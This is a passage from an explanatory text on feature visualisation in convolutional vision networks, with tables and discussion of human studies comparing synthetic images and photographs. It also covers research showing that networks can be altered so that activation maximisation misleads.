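| Image | Before ReLU, top to bottom | Mean | After ReLU | Mean |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Eye in cell 2, mouth in cell 3 | −1, 1, −1, −1 | −0.5 | 0, 1, 0, 0 | 0.25 |
| Mouth in cell 2, eye in cell 3 | 0, −1, 0, −1 | −0.5 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 |

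The filter detects an eye above a mouth, but its mean response before the ReLU is −0.5 for both images. Maximising that mean encourages eyes and mouths in any order. The mean after the ReLU distinguishes the two images, and so does the neuron objective, since the highest response at any one position is 1 in the upright face and 0 in the other image.

Synthetic images can still have structure, because ReLUs follow the earlier layers and so the channel objective still depends on the arrangements those layers detect. The example doesn't show how much the last filter's arrangement affects the finished image. Comparing images made before and after the ReLU, or with the two objectives, would help show this. Borowski and colleagues left single-position images for future work.

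### Channels with several preferred patterns

Some channels respond to things that seem unrelated. Olah and colleagues show one in GoogLeNet that responds to cats, foxes and car bodies. A single optimised image can easily leave some of these out.

Suppose such a channel responds with 10 to a cat pattern and 8 to a car pattern, and that each of 16 cells can hold one of the two. Filling every cell with cats gives a mean of 10. Replacing half of them with cars lowers it to 9, so the image with the highest mean contains no cars. In practice the search finds a local maximum, which may not be the highest, and the starting noise can affect which pattern appears. A viewer who saw only cats in the resulting image would not learn that the channel also responds to cars.

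An optimised image can also suggest an arrangement that isn't needed to activate the channel. For one channel, a single image showed two eyes beneath a curved edge, which suggested that the channel detected the tops of dogs' heads. When Olah and colleagues optimised several images and rewarded differences between them, some had no eyes and one had curves in the opposite direction. The channel seemed to respond mainly to fur. Photographs that activated it broadly supported this, and one showed a spoon with a similar colour and texture.

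To measure the differences, they used Gram matrices, the tables of co-occurring features from texture synthesis. If G_a is the matrix for image a, the diversity term is

−Σ_a Σ_{b≠a} cos(G_a, G_b),

where cos is the cosine similarity, which is 1 when two matrices are proportional. A Lucid notebook optimises four images at once for a channel that responds to balls, and subtracts 100 times their similarity from the channel objective. The images then show several kinds of ball.

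Because Gram matrices don't record where features occur, the diversity term rewards different features and combinations of features, but not different arrangements of the same features. It is therefore better at showing that a channel responds to both footballs and golf balls than at showing that a channel responds to two layouts of the same parts.

Rewarding the optimised images for differing from one another can also introduce irrelevant details, such as eyes. Searching through photographs avoids this and can show responses at every strength, but photographs contain many things that merely accompany the feature. The optimisation can also start from varied photographs instead of noise, so that it moves towards different maxima. Olah and colleagues judge that early work of this kind had limited success. They conclude that single channels may not be the right units for understanding a network.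 The same concern motivated the sparse autoencoder that split one curve channel into several directions.

### Synthetic images compared with photographs

Advocates of synthetic images argue that these images separate what causes a channel to respond from what merely appears alongside the cause. Dog eyes nearly always come with dog faces, so photographs might not show which of the two a channel responds to, whereas an optimised image might contain only eyes. Borowski and colleagues tested whether people can use such images to predict a channel's response.

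Participants saw nine images that strongly activated a GoogLeNet channel and nine that activated it very little. They then chose which of two new photographs would activate it strongly. The example images were either synthetic images or photographs. In the first experiment, ten people familiar with CNNs judged 45 channels. They were right 82 percent of the time with synthetic images and 92 percent with photographs. They were also more confident with photographs and, when correct, answered about 3.7 seconds faster.

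A second experiment with 23 people, 13 of them laypeople, used 80 channels and found no significant difference between experts and laypeople. The gap between synthetic and natural images was larger than in the first experiment. Participants answered correctly 72 percent of the time with synthetic images and 91 percent with natural ones. When they saw only a single strongly activating image, they were correct 64 percent of the time with synthetic images and 73 percent with natural ones. Choosing channels that looked easy to interpret barely helped in the first experiment, so the problem was not confined to unusually obscure channels.

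Photographs had an advantage because the test images were also photographs. Borowski and colleagues reply that explanations should help people understand how a network responds to natural images. Their reply is reasonable for that purpose, but it doesn't settle whether synthetic images are better at isolating a cause.

The experiment also relied on spatial means. Borowski and colleagues optimised the synthetic images for a high or low mean and ranked the photographs by their means, so participants only had to predict whether a photograph's mean was high. They could do this without knowing where the channel responded. The 92 percent is therefore evidence that photographs help people predict a mean, not that people understood the whole feature map.

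Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, came closer to testing location. They made two copies of a photograph that strongly activated a channel and covered a different part of each with a patch. One patch was placed where it lowered the activation most, and the other where it left the activation highest. Participants had to choose the copy with the higher activation, again measured as the channel's spatial average.

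Fifty online workers took part in each of five conditions. Three groups saw example images that were synthetic, photographs or a mixture. A fourth saw photographs blurred everywhere except the part most important to the channel, and a control group saw no examples. The table gives the main results of the two studies in percent correct, where guessing would give 50.

| Test | Synthetic images | Photographs | No examples |
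| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Borowski and colleagues, first experiment | 82 | 92 | Near chance |
| Borowski and colleagues, second experiment | 72 | 91 | Not tested |
| Borowski and colleagues, one image | 64 | 73 | Not tested |
| Zimmermann and colleagues, covered patches | 67 | 66 to 67 | 60 |

Synthetic images helped people a little with the covered patches, but no more than photographs did. Someone who knew nothing about the channel could have been right 63 percent of the time by choosing the copy whose patch covered the less varied part of the picture. If synthetic images isolated causes as well as their advocates claim, they should have helped more than photographs, which also show whatever surrounds the feature.

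The blurred photographs showed where the important part was, but they did no better. Missing location information was therefore not the only obstacle. People may have seen the right region without working out which of its features mattered, which can also happen with a saliency map.

These results come from 18 channels of one network, and accuracy differed greatly between them. A channel that seemed to detect a yellow and black pattern was easy, while accuracy was close to chance for others. The patches were also large, at 90 by 90 pixels, or about a sixth of the image's area, so they could not separate an eye from the face around it if they covered both.

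*Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) extended the first kind of test to 767 units in nine networks, with more than 1,900 online workers. People shown photographs were right about 80 percent of the time for every network. The researchers did not test synthetic images on vision transformers, but in every network where they did, these images helped less than photographs. Neither larger networks nor larger training sets made the units easier to understand.

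Training a ResNet-50 to resist adversarial changes made its synthetic images more useful, but photographs were still far more useful. The researchers don't specify in the main text how they reduced a feature map to one number, but they adapted the task from the two earlier studies, which both used the spatial mean.

Accuracy also depended heavily on the test photographs. Zimmermann and colleagues first used the ones that activated a unit most and least in all of ImageNet. When they used slightly less extreme ones, from the 99th percentile of the unit's activations, accuracy with photographs dropped sharply and accuracy with synthetic images fell almost to chance. Knowing what activates a unit most apparently gives people little idea of how it responds to other images, even ones that still activate it strongly.

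Zimmermann and colleagues found no reliable relationship between people's accuracy at interpreting channels and measures of how localised the activation was within each feature map, such as local contrast. A clear peak in a feature map therefore doesn't guarantee that people can tell what the channel detects.

### Pictures that don't match the network's behaviour

If a synthetic image is to explain a channel, it should activate the channel for the same reasons as photographs do. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, showed that one can build a network in which it doesn't. They took a GoogLeNet with one unit F that responds to feathers and another, D, that responds to doughnuts. They added a small classifier E that outputs 1 for natural photographs and 0 for the images that arise during activation maximisation. With a large constant k, the circuit computes

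B = ReLU(D − kE),

C = ReLU(F − k(1 − E)),

A = B + C.

For a photograph, E is 1, so B is 0 and A equals F. For a synthetic image, E is 0, so C is 0 and A equals D. Unit A therefore responds to feathers in photographs, but activation maximisation produces a picture of a doughnut. Geirhos and colleagues applied the circuit to every unit in the last layer, and the network's ImageNet accuracy fell only from 69.1 to 68.7 percent. They could also make activation maximisation produce the Mona Lisa for these units.

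Synthetic images usually activate a channel much more than photographs do. Geirhos and colleagues used this difference in a second trick, which needed no classifier, by adding filters that respond only to activations above the range found in photographs. All 512 channels in one layer of a ResNet-50 then produced nearly the same picture, while the network's accuracy did not change.

Both demonstrations require deliberately altering the network. To test an unaltered GoogLeNet, Geirhos and colleagues made synthetic images for its output classes and compared how these images and photographs of the same classes activated its earlier layers. They scaled the similarity so that 1 meant as similar as two photographs of the same class, and 0 meant as similar as photographs of different classes. The synthetic images scored close to 0 through the first two thirds of the network, and their scores rose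 only in the last third.

This is good evidence that the network processed the synthetic images differently from photographs, even when both reached a high class score. It doesn't show which difference between the images was responsible, since unnatural colours, fine patterns and repeated parts could all change the activations. Geirhos and colleagues conclude that the method does not explain how networks process natural images, and advise using synthetic images to generate ideas and testing those ideas by other means. However, their test covered only one version of the method, applied to the outputs of one network. Images made for channels in intermediate layers might do better or worse.

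One possible improvement is to make the synthetic images look more natural. MACO, a method that Thomas Fel and colleagues introduced in 2023, describes an image as a sum of waves and fixes the strength of each frequency at its average in natural photographs. The search can then change only the phases, which determine where the waves' peaks and troughs lie. This prevents fine patterns from dominating the image but still lets the layout vary. MACO can also mark the parts of the synthetic image that mattered most during the search, but this doesn't show where the feature occurs in photographs.

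### What the maximum can guarantee

Geirhos and colleagues also asked what someone could predict about a unit from its extremes alone. Suppose its responses range from 0 to 10, and someone knows exactly which images produce 0 and 10. If they guess 5 for every other image, they will never be off by more than 5.

The proof shows that the two extreme images cannot guarantee a better result without already knowing a lot about the unit. For any neural network, there is another with the same extreme images and the same extreme responses that behaves very differently between those extremes. The images cannot even guarantee a correct answer about whether a response is closer to the maximum or the minimum. Knowing that the function is piecewise linear or always increasing doesn't help. Exact prediction is possible only in very simple cases, such as a straight-line function of a single input.

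The guarantee concerns the worst case, and trained channels may not behave that way. Participants who judged channels from synthetic images were right 82 percent of the time, so the images contained useful information about those channels. But that test used photographs from the two ends of the scale. Accuracy fell almost to chance with less extreme photographs, as one would expect if the maximum reveals little about the responses in between.

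The same limit applies to photographs if people see only the ones that activate the channel most and least. A collection can also include photographs that activate it moderately, and each photograph's feature map shows where the channel responded. A synthetic image made with the channel objective is optimised for a high mean, so even a perfect maximum would not show how the channel's responses are arranged in an ordinary photograph.
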